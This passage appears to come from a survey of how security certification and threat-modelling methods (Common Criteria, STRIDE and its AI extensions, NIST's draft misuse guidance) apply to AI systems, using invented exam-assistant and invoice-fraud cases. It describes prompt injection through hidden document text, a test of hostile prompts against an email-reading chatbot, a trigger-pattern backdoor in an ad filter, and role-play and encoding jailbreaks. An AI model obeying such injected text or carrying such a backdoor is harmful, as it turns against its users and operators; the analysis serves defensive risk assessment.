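*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a case under a related standard, FIPS 140. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant device in which banks kept cryptographic keys, earned the highest grade, but the evaluation left out the software that controlled how people could use the keys. This software was supposed to stop anyone from extracting strong 112-bit keys encrypted with a weak 56-bit key, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility. But an attacker could create two weak keys, find both this way, join them into a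 key that the device accepted as strong, and use it to extract the other strong keys. In 2001, finding the weak keys took two days.

Supporters can cite government oversight as a safeguard against lenient laboratories, since a government body licenses the laboratories and issues the certificates. Murdoch and colleagues doubt this safeguard because they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards told them they had lost business because of those standards. Their best-known example, however, partly supports the oversight, because a licensed laboratory had evaluated the product without the involvement of a government certification body. The product was a device for entering card PINs in shops. Its vendor advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but a criminal could tap it with a paperclip through a small hole in the case.

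A protection profile, which is a shared set of threats and requirements for a whole category of products, is a better way to stop vendors from choosing convenient threats. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes one for web browsers that covers how they handle cookies, delete browsing data and isolate the part that displays web pages. The United States now requires exact conformance, which means a product's security target must match the profile and can add or remove requirements only where the profile allows it. A vendor can therefore no longer drop a threat because its product handles it badly. The vendor can also read the tests in advance and run them itself, which saves money. In Patel's classification, seven of nine types of evaluation failure come from decisions that a product team controls.

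A profile's tests, however, have to suit every product in its category, and Patel notes that evaluations based on profiles consider only an attacker of Basic potential, with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Products that governments want to certify tend to attract more capable attackers. The US scheme has therefore largely taken the choice of threats away from the vendor, but it has also given up the option of grading a product against stronger attackers.

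### What would carry over to a general-purpose model

The Common Criteria's way of documenting security would carry over to AI systems almost unchanged. A university deploying an AI assistant could write each threat as an agent, a harmful action and an asset, connect every safeguard to a threat, and list untested assumptions separately, such as that only students use student accounts. "This filter withstands Enhanced-Basic attackers" would be more informative than "this filter is robust". Some AI companies already name the kinds of attackers they consider in their safety policies.

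The scoring would carry over to jailbreaks if evaluators scored the discovery of an attack separately from its use, as they already do for smart cards. The general table has a single score that includes the time spent on discovery. An expert (6 points) might take three weeks (4 points) to find wording that gets past a filter, for a total of 10, or Enhanced-Basic. If he posts it online, a layman can copy it in a minute and scores 0. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from the industry association GlobalPlatform, compares the two tables. GlobalPlatform calls attacks that scale "catastrophic" for connected devices, and the same reasoning applies to a model that millions of people can reach.

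The points might provide a rough measure of uplift. An attack that takes an expert (6) a month (4), with sensitive knowledge of the product (7) and moderate opportunity (4), scores 21, or High. If a model let a layman do the expert's part in the same time, the score would fall to 15, or Moderate. Under the methodology, freely available attack tools can already make up for a lack of expertise. An evaluator would still have to show by experiment that the layman succeeds.

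The required functions would not carry over well to machine learning. Evaluators of a firewall can list the functions it claims and test each one. Patel points out that a machine-learning component's behaviour is a learned function that nobody can list, that its version changes whenever its parameters do, and that testers discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. It is unclear what security requirements even a simple classifier should meet. Requirements for a general-purpose model are harder still to define, because people use it for purposes its developer never considered, and the list of threats grows with the list of uses.

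Work on AI profiles has started with the narrower problem of attacks on AI systems. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the abstract of a talk for the International Common Criteria Conference, proposes a modular profile for machine-learning systems, linked to a draft European cybersecurity standard. Evaluators would use conventional penetration testing, trying to break in as an attacker would, and concentrate on assets specific to AI. This could give buyers useful assurance that a system resists attacks such as theft of its parameters.

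The standard fits phishing with a working model less well. The Common Criteria defines an asset as something that the product's owner presumably values, and a university that owns an assistant does not obviously value the passwords of two hundred strangers at another company. A developer could stretch the definition by declaring that it values public safety. It would then need to define a successful attack, because the phisher's request would score close to zero, just like an honest customer's. To measure how much the model helped the phisher, an evaluator would also need to score the same fraud without the model, which the standard does not require.

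## STRIDE and its extensions: trustworthiness properties as the things attacked

STRIDE is Microsoft's checklist for finding threats, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Vendors can also use it when they write a security target for the Common Criteria. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), by Adam Shostack, who was then in charge of threat modeling in Microsoft's security programme, traces the company's approach back to an internal document that Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder wrote in 1999. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) pairs each threat with the security property it violates. The last column gives invented examples about a university's AI assistant that answers questions about exam rules.

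| Threat | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A student logs in as a member of staff |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody changes an exam date in the stored rules |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A member of staff changes a rule and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The assistant shows one student another's questions |
| Denial of service | Availability | Somebody floods the assistant with long questions the night before an exam |
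| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Hidden text in a document makes the assistant open staff-only files for a student |

Each threat in the table violates one property, so an assessor can start from either and find the other. Tampering, for example, is paired with integrity. NIST does not match its seven characteristics to attacks, so an assessor has to identify the attacks separately.

### Applying STRIDE to a small AI application

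The analyst first draws a diagram of the system with four kinds of element: programs, stores of data, flows of data, and the people or outside systems at the edges. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that the designer trusts and parts that he does not. Hernan and colleagues then assign threats to each kind of element. All six apply to programs. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to stores and flows, and spoofing and repudiation apply to people and outside systems. This gives a simple count:

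threats to check = 6 × programs + 3 × stores + 3 × flows + 2 × people or outside systems

The exam assistant might have one program, two stores (the rules and a log of conversations) and two kinds of user (students, and the staff who edit the rules). Data flows in both directions between the program and each store and kind of user, which makes eight flows. The analyst therefore has 40 threats to check: 6 for the program, 6 for the stores, 24 for the flows and 4 for the users. Shostack would add one more, because someone who deletes the log can deny what they did.

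Many of the 41 threats are trivial, but STRIDE has no scale for ranking them. An outsider who reads the exam rules on their way to the program does no harm because the rules are public, whereas reading a student's question about extra time for a disability is serious. Microsoft's diagrams typically had between 10 and 150 elements, so the lists of threats could become very long. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) counts this "threat explosion" among the method's well-known weaknesses.

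Even a complete list proves little about the whole system. Hernan and colleagues warn that parts that each resist spoofing may not resist it when combined, often because the larger system breaks an assumption that one part relied on. For example, a folder of documents is fairly harmless while only people read it, but hidden instructions in it become dangerous once an AI assistant reads it too.

Researchers disagree about where such attacks belong in the table. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) classifies defeating a model's safeguards as elevation of privilege, because the user gains abilities the developer meant to withhold. *ASTRIDE* (2025) instead adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. Hernan and colleagues advised readers on a similar question, "Don't get too hung up over the terminology," and the choice here probably matters little as long as somebody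 checks for the attack.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their version on a test chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and about 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they stripped formatting from the emails and marked them as separate from the chatbot's own instructions, about 15% succeeded. The rates are evidently rounded, because the 85% success rate given for one category of 30 attempts would mean 25.5 successes. An attempt could count as a success even if the chatbot only strayed from its permitted topics. Real attackers would rewrite the prompts that failed, so their success rate may well be higher than 15%.

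### Redefining the properties for machine learning

An earlier framework with the same name, *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021), kept the six threats and redefined the six properties for machine learning. Under its definition, a model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise. A model that answers instantly but at random is therefore unavailable, although a network administrator would consider it to be running well. This definition brings part of reliability into a security checklist. An attacker could violate availability by adding enough random examples to the training data to make any model trained on it useless.

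Their definition of confidentiality is more exact. Suppose a developer trains a model F on examples that include one patient's record, e, then replaces e with a random record and trains a second model, F′. F is confidential if someone who observes F can infer no more about e than someone who observes F′. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, cannot meet this standard. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new item the label of the most similar item in its training data, so it has to contain all of that data, and anyone who receives the classifier also receives the patient's record.

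Mauri and Damiani then list the ways each kind of data can fail and match the failures to threats. Raw data, for instance, fails when it does not represent the population the model will serve. The usual cause is carelessness, but they cite reports of companies that published biased data on purpose, hoping competitors would train on it and build worse products. Someone auditing one of those competitors' models for bias might detect the flaw but would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

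The industrial case is a European renewable energy company that uses sensor readings from power stations to predict equipment failures. Devices at each station sign the readings, the company adds labels, and a separate platform trains the model. The analysis of tampering has two main branches, inserting false readings and switching the labels on genuine ones. The signatures block false readings but don't protect the labels, because the company adds them later. Someone following a general instruction to protect the training data could easily have missed this gap.

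The ranking of the threats is less convincing. Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, a scheme in which analysts rate a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then average the five ratings. Tampering scored (7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 4.4 and spoofing scored 4.0, so changing a single rating by two points could make the scores equal. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. Shostack objects that DREAD's numbers have no defined scales and can make a judgment look like a calculation.

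The case illustrates the method but hardly tests it. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues object that analysts have to match assets to threats by hand, and that Mauri and Damiani tried the method on only one system, without involving users. They built a tool that suggests threats from a diagram, and asked participants to recreate a threat model experts had made for a healthcare platform. They report that the tool helped, though they admit nobody can prove the experts' model was complete.

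### Fairness and accuracy as targets

Fairness is not among STRIDE's six properties. Senior and Taylor (2025), in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, add it, along with accuracy, to Spyderisk, a risk assessment tool from the University of Southampton. The user draws a system, and the software searches the drawing for patterns in which the loss of one property causes the loss of another. One such chain runs:

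corrupted training data → unreliable training algorithm → wrong model parameters → unreliable model → inaccurate predictions

The user enters how much they trust each component, and the software calculates how likely each loss is. If a loss has a more likely cause than the one already counted, the software raises the loss's likelihood, and it repeats this until no likelihood rises. Ten moderately likely causes therefore seem to raise a loss's likelihood no more than one does. The software also suggests controls. In this chain, the developer could validate the model and catch the wrong parameters before anyone relied on its predictions.

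The same chain applies whether a saboteur or a careless clerk corrupted the data, so one analysis can cover both attacks and accidents. But validation may work less well against a saboteur, who could design a change whose effects appear only on inputs the testers are unlikely to try.

Senior and Taylor describe this as initial work. They encoded several threats and found that the software linked them into chains as intended, but they do not report a trial on a working system.

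### Combining several methods

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further and combine eight existing methods of analysis in *Beyond STRIDE*, a poster for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They want designers to consider eight attributes: security, safety, reliability, transparency, accountability, fairness, human-centricity and privacy. None of the 40 earlier studies they reviewed covered more than two.

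Using STRIDE alone, Lee and colleagues derived 27 requirements, which covered 24% of the technical obligations in the European Union's AI Act and none of those on transparency or human oversight. The combined framework produced 103 requirements, which covered 98 of 100 obligations. The comparison is rather favorable to the combined framework, because Microsoft did not design STRIDE to cover transparency. Lee and colleagues also consulted AI standards and directives when they chose their attributes, so a close match with the Act was likely.

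They also asked outside evaluators to assess three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The evaluators' judgments were 92.2% consistent, which suggests that different people can apply the framework in the same way, though consistent judgments can still be wrong. The team then came second of 47 in a red-team competition run by South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety. Its techniques included asking a model to play a role and encoding requests to get them past filters, both of which correspond to threats in the framework. This is weak evidence for the framework as a whole, because both techniques are standard jailbreaks and a skilled team might have done as well without it.

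Their most useful result is a set of hazards in which AI agents do harm through fully authorised actions. They identified these using STPA, a safety engineering method in which analysts look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances even if no component failed. Suppose the exam assistant has permission to cancel bookings, misreads a question, and cancels a student's exam. Nobody has attacked the system or exceeded a permission, so an analyst using STRIDE would have no reason to record the mistake.

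PLOT4ai, a library of threats for AI projects, covers a similarly wide range in a simpler form. Barberá released it in 2022 with 86 threats, after three years of research, and it now has more than 100 (Barberá, 2025, *PLOT4AI 2.0*). Its eight categories include cybersecurity, bias and discrimination, and safety and environmental impact, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *PLOT4AI*. Its threats include anything that could go wrong, even problems with no attacker, such as a model's electricity consumption. Some categories are therefore closer to a property checklist than to a threat model.

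Covering more properties also brings more conflicts. LINDDUN, an older privacy checklist with the same structure as STRIDE, lists non-repudiation as a threat, whereas in STRIDE it is a property to protect. Both make sense, because the university wants proof of who changed an exam rule, but a student who asks the assistant about a mental health problem would prefer that nobody could prove it. A designer who uses both checklists has to decide which records to keep.

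### Attackers, assets or design

In all these methods, analysts begin with the system or its properties. Security specialists have long argued about whether to begin with the attackers instead. Shostack (2008), in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, compares starting from assets, from attackers, and from the design of the software. He prefers the design, because engineers know what they are building and can draw it. He thinks starting from attackers works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine, but less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers.

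His practical objection is that most engineers have no idea how attackers work. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on the blog Shostack + Friends, he compares the advice to telling people to think like a professional chef, when most of them could not plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), on the same blog, he recalls a Microsoft developer who told him that if Shostack expected him to read a book about attackers, Shostack could write the product's features in the meantime.

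Shostack also doubts that experts do much better. In *Modeling Attackers and Their Motives*, another post on Shostack + Friends, he argues that people who concentrate on one group of attackers tend to overlook others and to expect the group to repeat last year's methods. He adds that even the largest and best-funded intelligence agencies make serious mistakes, such as the CIA's failure to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union. Details about the attackers may not change the defence either. The "sophisticated" groups in the reports he had read got in through phishing, so a company that could not stop phishing had little to gain from studying their motives.

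The objection is stronger for widely used products. Shostack notes that customers who use the same software in different settings face different attackers, so its maker has difficulty estimating the attackers' resources and motives. Developers of general-purpose AI models have the same difficulty.

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), from Intel, argue for starting from assets. They define eight types of AI asset, such as datasets, inputs and model parameters, and nine abilities an adversary might have over each. For example, an adversary might be able to read all of an asset, only infer facts about it, or add to it without seeing the rest. Defenders work out which of these abilities an adversary could obtain in their system. An attack is feasible if the adversary could obtain every ability it requires, or a stronger one in its place.

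One of their examples is a filter that blocks extremist advertisements. An attacker adds advertisements with a faint visual pattern and the label "benign" to the filter's training data. Later he puts the same pattern on an extremist advertisement, and the filter lets it through. For the attack to work, he must be able to add to the training data, make small changes to the advertisements that the filter checks, and afford advertising space.

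The main advantage is that defenders analyse their system once and can then check each new attack against the results. They can also include a dataset or model they bought, by stating what they assume about it and why. This helps when the seller will not reveal how it made the product, because defenders cannot reliably diagram a system they cannot see. The Intel researchers illustrate the method on a document search system and a programming assistant, but do not compare its results with those of other methods. They recommend combining it with catalogues of known attacks.

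John Kelsey, a former security consultant, gave a good reply to Shostack in defense of attacker thinking. In a comment under Shostack's 2008 post, he argued that its main purpose is to stop designers from looking for reasons why attacks are impossible. He had often found serious flaws just by asking a designer why he couldn't do one thing or another. The designers usually had all the information they needed, but they liked their systems and had not looked for ways to break them. This approach doesn't require an accurate profile of any attacker, so an engineer can do it with a diagram of the system.

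Profiles can also be based on real data. Shostack (2014), in *Attacker Lists*, reprints a set that Dave Aucsmith and two colleagues at Microsoft based on FBI data about cyberattacks. They sorted attackers by four motives and four levels of skill, and found that the data fell into eight types. One profile is of a computer technician who repeatedly attacked her local library's website over a 25-cent fine. Shostack accepts that profiles based on thorough research may be useful, but he suspects that many projects will fail at this and hopes his lists will help them fail faster.

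Beyer argues that leaving out the attacker is a weakness of STRIDE, whose list of properties "says nothing about who the actor is or whether the action was authorised". For example, an administrator who deliberately releases a sabotaged update may pass every permission check. Beyer's method, TRACE, therefore has analysts list the people who could affect a system, including insiders, and ask what each could cause as well as what each is allowed to do. He compares TRACE with nine established methods and gives it full marks on every dimension he scores, which is not very surprising because he chose the dimensions. He leaves testing for later. His criticism of STRIDE still seems right, and it applies to customers as well as administrators.

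### An attacker who needs the system to work

STRIDE would largely miss the student who uses the university's assistant to write phishing emails. He logs in as himself, changes no data, reads nothing confidential and does not slow the service down. If the assistant writes the emails when asked, he doesn't exceed his permissions either. He might later deny having written them, but a reliable log could only settle that after the emails had gone out.

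The wider lists of properties are not much more help. Mauri and Damiani define availability as requiring useful outputs, which are what he wants. In Senior and Taylor's chain, the harm is an inaccurate prediction, but he benefits from accurate ones. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's version would cover him only if he had to get past a refusal.

STRIDE covers phishing when the victims' employer draws the diagram. The fake login page then counts as spoofing, and Shostack cites phishing as an example of what goes wrong when designers leave people out of their security models. The employer could respond with a better mail filter or a login that does not depend on passwords alone. But the university's diagram of its assistant would normally include neither the fake page nor the victims. An analyst who added them would still have no baseline for judging whether the assistant had made any difference.

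## NIST's guidance on misuse: a standards body starts from the attacker

NIST's guidance on misuse starts with attackers who need the model to work properly, such as phishers. An analyst using STRIDE or NIST's seven characteristics could easily miss them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary, and its main readers are the companies that develop foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. A model counts as dual-use if it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

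According to the introduction, misuse risk depends not only on the model but also on attackers' motivations, resources and constraints, the applications people build around the model, and society's defences. The institute cites Narayanan and Kapoor's essay when it returns to this point.

The guidance applies only to marginal risk, and a footnote excludes accidents, so it doesn't cover a wrong account number on an invoice.

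In another footnote, the institute distinguishes unauthorised access, such as breaking into a developer's computers, from unauthorised use, in which people misuse access that they hold legitimately. The student who uses his university account for phishing is an example of unauthorised use.

### The seven objectives

| Objective | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Describes possible attackers and estimates the harm they could do, before training the model |
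| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Decides which safeguards each expected ability would require |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | Guards the model's parameters against thieves, including employees |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Tests the model's abilities and has red teams attack its safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and decides how to release the model |
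| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Looks for misuse after release and protects researchers who report flaws |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publishes its methods and results, and reports cases of misuse |

The first and fourth objectives contain most of the method. The developer begins by studying proxy models, which are already in use and should have abilities similar to those of the planned model. If criminals already use a weaker model for fraud, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new one.

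### A threat profile for invoice fraud

The developer then writes a list of threat profiles. In practice 1.2, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gives a profile four elements: the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the relevance of the model's abilities to each task, and the harm itself. A hypothetical profile for mass invoice fraud might begin with a gang of five people who want money and have ordinary computer skills. They can afford to rent servers and already use free AI models, but they have no contacts inside the companies they target and will give up if the fraud stops paying.

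The second and third elements fit in a table:

| Task | Relevance of the model |
|---|---|
| Find out who pays the invoices at each company | High: it can search and sort public information quickly |
| Write a different email for each person | High: this takes the gang most of its time |
| Build a fake login page | Some, though the gang can buy one ready-made |
| Get the emails past the companies' filters | Slight: varied wording may help a little |
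| Move the money before a bank can stop the payment | Almost none: the gang needs bank accounts and people to empty them |

The fourth element is the harm, which includes the stolen money, the staff time companies spend on recovery, and the cost of extra defences.

Unlike the assets in a Common Criteria security target, the stolen money belongs to strangers, and the thief uses the model as one of several tools. The table helps the developer see where a safeguard could work, although banks can do more about the last task than any developer can.

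One ability may need several profiles. The institute's example is software that finds security flaws automatically, which a criminal organisation and a national government would use differently. The institute also tells developers to draw on real data, case studies or experts, to explain why their list is adequate, and to plan how they will update it. The list may still be incomplete because, as the institute acknowledges, people can use foundation models in areas the developer never considered.

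### From a profile to marginal risk

In practice 1.3, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each profile, taking into account the tools attackers already have. An appendix on cyberattacks explains how to do this for common crimes. The developer starts from the losses a type of crime already causes, then estimates how the model would change them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes three ways a model could increase these losses. Automation lets each attacker make more attempts, attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility lets more people make attempts.

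In its numerical example, a model fully automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then make 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attempts, so losses rise by 25% if everything else stays the same.

The invoice gang shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In this invented version, losses are proportional to the number of campaigns that all such gangs can run:

| Tools available to the gangs | Hours of work per campaign | Losses per year |
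|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | $25 million |
| Existing free models | 25 | $40 million |
| The new model | 20 | $50 million |

The new model adds $25 million a year in losses compared with no AI, but the guidance calls for a comparison with the free models, which puts the marginal risk at $10 million a year. If the model also made each attempt 10% more likely to succeed and drew in 20% more fraudsters, losses would be $40 million × 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.2 = $66 million, and the marginal risk would rise to $26 million.

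These calculations are simplified, and NIST warns that extra attempts may bring in less than earlier ones because the remaining targets are harder, or more because cheaper attacks attract new criminals. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood, using estimates from several independent experts or from past attacks. It also says there is no consensus on how best to model these risks.

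### Testers who have less time than the attackers

Estimates like these require evidence about what the model can do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends, in Practice 4.1, starting with cheap tests. Testers could have the model write invoice emails and compare them with an expert's. If the results are inconclusive or suggest danger, they move on to more expensive tests, such as an authorised phishing exercise on a company's own staff.

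Testers should also try to get the best performance out of the model by improving their instructions, giving it software tools or training it further. If attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, the testers have to allow for the difference when they interpret the results. Suppose they spend a week on the invoice emails and 60% are convincing. A gang with six months would probably find better instructions, so 60% is closer to a minimum for what the gang could achieve. The institute gives no formula for the adjustment but suggests leaving a margin of safety before release, and a larger one for risks that are more severe or less certain.

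Tests that are easy to run can make a model seem either less or more dangerous than it is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warned in its comments on the first draft that such tests can miss abilities a model has. For example, a model that fails to exploit one kind of software flaw may still exploit others, especially if an attacker gives it the right documents. NIST's second draft still illustrates the problem with the opposite error, a test that wrongly suggests danger, but its advice to get the best performance out of the model does address MIRI's concern.

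In an appendix on measurement, the institute says that poor performance on one step can strongly indicate that a model would do badly on the whole task. This advice is more doubtful. It is reasonable if the model has to work alone, but the invoice gang can build or buy a login page itself, so a model that is very bad at making web pages could still save the gang most of its working time. Testers can't interpret a failed step without knowing whether the attacker needs help with it, which is one reason to write the profile first.

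### Red teams matched to an attacker

Under Practice 4.2, which covers safeguards, the developer gives a red team a clearly defined goal and compares the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the attacker is the gang, the goal might be to get the finished product to write two hundred different invoice emails in one day with its fraud filters on.

A red team usually has less time than real attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests compensating by giving the team extra access to the model or dividing its task into easier parts. The team should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would, and the developer should consider waiving its terms of service so that testers don't risk punishment. If the real task would be dangerous, the team can attempt a substitute that is at least as easy. If the team fails at an easier task with more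 help than attackers would have, that is good evidence that attackers would fail too. Success is harder to interpret, because the team might have failed without the extra help.

The team also needs the right expertise. CDT, a civil-liberties group, and Data & Society, a research institute, warned in joint comments on the first draft that specialists in complex cyberattacks might neglect simple phishing. They recommended including people who study social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or information. They also wanted developers to teach red teams the known jailbreaks, because many attackers can copy a published one. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute added domain expertise and diversity of perspectives to its criteria for choosing a team. It also weakened its advice that developers rely on outside experts who are meaningfully independent of them,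 making independence only one factor to consider.

NIST acknowledges that developers may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and that realistic imitation can be dangerous or unethical. For example, a developer cannot ethically measure invoice fraud by defrauding real companies. NIST also says that test results may not carry over to real situations, that safeguards are often brittle, and that few methods exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate. A developer could follow every recommendation and still have only a rough idea of what the gang would achieve.

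### How much risk is too much?

In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to set a risk threshold for each threat profile and to release a model only if the risk was within their tolerance. Industry and safety researchers both doubted that anyone could measure the risk well enough, but they drew different conclusions.

SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" if they did not yet have technical guidance. It feared that voluntary advice would become compulsory, and pointed out that Colorado's AI law already incorporated NIST guidance. It also expected people to interpret managing risk as reducing the chance of harm to zero, which would be especially hard for developers of open-weight models, who have less control over how people use their models.

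Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that developers should base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because risk estimates were too unreliable. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. This approach makes sense for the invoice gang, because a tester can check whether a model's emails deceive as many volunteers as an expert's do but can't directly test whether the model will add $10 million to fraud losses. Risk estimates would still help a developer decide where to set the threshold.

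MIRI thought the uncertainty called for more caution and might be too great for measurements to guide action. It wanted independent experts to scrutinise the thresholds and, ideally, outsiders to set or approve them. Its example was a promise not to deploy a model in a way that had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing over 1,000 people. MIRI admitted that there was no good way to tell whether a developer had kept such a promise. For the most severe risks, it therefore wanted an independently assessed safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Schuett and colleagues also recommended safety cases for the most capable models.

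The institute received comments from more than 70 experts, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the second draft. In that draft, the institute added the appendices on measurement, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological risks. It also put more weight on marginal risk and gave more advice to companies other than the original developer; SIIA had requested both changes. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

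The second draft dropped the threshold for each profile. Under it, developers match each expected ability to safeguards, which is closer to what Schuett and colleagues wanted, and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". The first draft included cancelling a deployment among the options when risk is too high, but the corresponding practice in the second mentions only modifying or delaying it. The institute also added in a footnote that the current state of the science may make some objectives hard to achieve fully.

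Some readers wanted thresholds restored, and Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) listed this first among five changes it requested for the final version.

The institute had good reason to doubt the numbers, but without a threshold the fraud assessment has no clear result. A developer can calculate a marginal risk of $10 million a year and still not know whether to release the model. Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, a product fails if an attacker of the stated strength can break it. Under the institute's guidance, as under NIST's framework, the organisation that judges the risk does not bear most of it. MIRI's proposal for outside approval would address that conflict of interest even if the threshold were only described roughly in words.

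### Harms that need no attacker

In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and referred readers to NIST's framework and other guidance on them. CDT and Data & Society objected that developers would conclude these harms mattered less. They also expected the exclusion to encourage narrow, mostly technical solutions.

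A focus on attackers could plausibly crowd out work on other harms, because a team that spends a month imitating criminals has less time for verifying account numbers. In 2024, though, this was still a prediction, since developers had barely begun to use the guidance. Much of the two groups' argument also concerned harms that do involve an attacker. They cited researchers who bypassed a model's safeguards and got it to respond to a request for a video game that rewarded violence against minorities. A developer could write a threat profile for this without changing the method, although the harm might not qualify as a serious risk to public safety under the guidance.

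Their point about safeguards is a bigger problem for a method based on attackers. They cite evidence that automated filters for training data disproportionately remove images of LGBTQ+ people, and warn that tools against fake intimate images could fail the same groups. A fraud filter could have a similar flaw. Suppose it blocks 90% of the gang's requests, but also refuses 1% of honest invoice emails by native English speakers and 8% of those by other people. A red team would report the 90%. Somebody would have to run a fairness test to find the gap between 1% and 8%, because the harm comes from the defence rather than from an attacker. In its list of possible safeguards, the U.S. AI Safety Institute mentions that they can reduce users' privacy and researchers' access, but not that they can be unfair.

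EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) went further and opposed a separate process for misuse. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, regards misuse as an extension of older AI risks and thinks one holistic process would be more efficient and more effective. It argues that attackers exploit the same weaknesses that harm ordinary users. For instance, an attacker could bias a model used in financial services and destabilise a market, or question a model to find out whether its training data included a particular person's record.

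These examples support a joint process for bias, privacy and attacks on the system. They are less persuasive about misuse, because the invoice gang doesn't need a model that is biased or leaks data. A single process would still have to include a profile of the gang and a comparison with its existing tools. EPIC's specific requests fit this, since it wanted to add data breaches and bias attacks to the threat profiles and privacy weaknesses to the red team's tasks.

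MIRI was also concerned about harms outside the scope, but it focused on other harms. It looked forward to guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. It added that criminals who use powerful models carelessly could make accidents more likely, so misuse and accidents are not fully separate.

The second draft still covers only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, so its scope has hardly changed. But it no longer explicitly lists bias and hallucination as exclusions, so readers get less warning of what it leaves out.

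### Using the guidance with the AI Risk Management Framework

The two documents share a definition of risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says organisations can consider its seven objectives "in conjunction with" the framework, the Generative AI Profile and an older NIST guide to risk assessment. It also suggests consulting the framework when planning how to manage misuse, and recommends both sets of guidance to companies that build on someone else's model.

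This integration is fairly weak. The institute does not match its objectives to the framework's four functions, although a developer could do most of that in an afternoon. Threat profiles belong in the map function, tests and red teams in measure, safeguards and release decisions in manage, and assigning responsibilities in govern. Deciding what to do when results conflict is harder. With the fraud filter, one team would report that it prevents millions of dollars in losses, and another that it treats non-native speakers unfairly. The institute tells developers to consider the costs and benefits of safeguards, but gives them no procedure for weighing the prevented losses against the unfair treatment.

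The first draft's wording was closer to the framework's. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described the draft as "building on" the framework and organised its purpose around the same four verbs: map, measure, manage and govern. In the second draft, the institute replaced them with anticipate, measure and mitigate. The practices are no less compatible with the framework than before, but NIST now presents them more as a companion to it than as an application of it.

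### Status in late 2026

The guidance still appears to be a draft. Comments on the second version closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST mentions no final version in its announcement. The guidance takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft appeared. The revocation did not cancel the guidance, which was voluntary, but a final version would need a new legal reference for the definition.

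Neither NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks nor its draft on uplift, both from November 2026, covers the same topics as its guidance on misuse. NIST is taking comments on the taxonomy until 18 December.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a separate document from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers cases where AI agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take.

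NIST has brought attacks and failures closer together in its work on incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A shared process is easier to justify after an incident than during testing. A company that has just paid a false invoice may not know whether a fraudster or a faulty model wrote it, but it needs to stop the payment either way.

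## Releasing open-weight models: the marginal-risk framework and the gpt-oss tests

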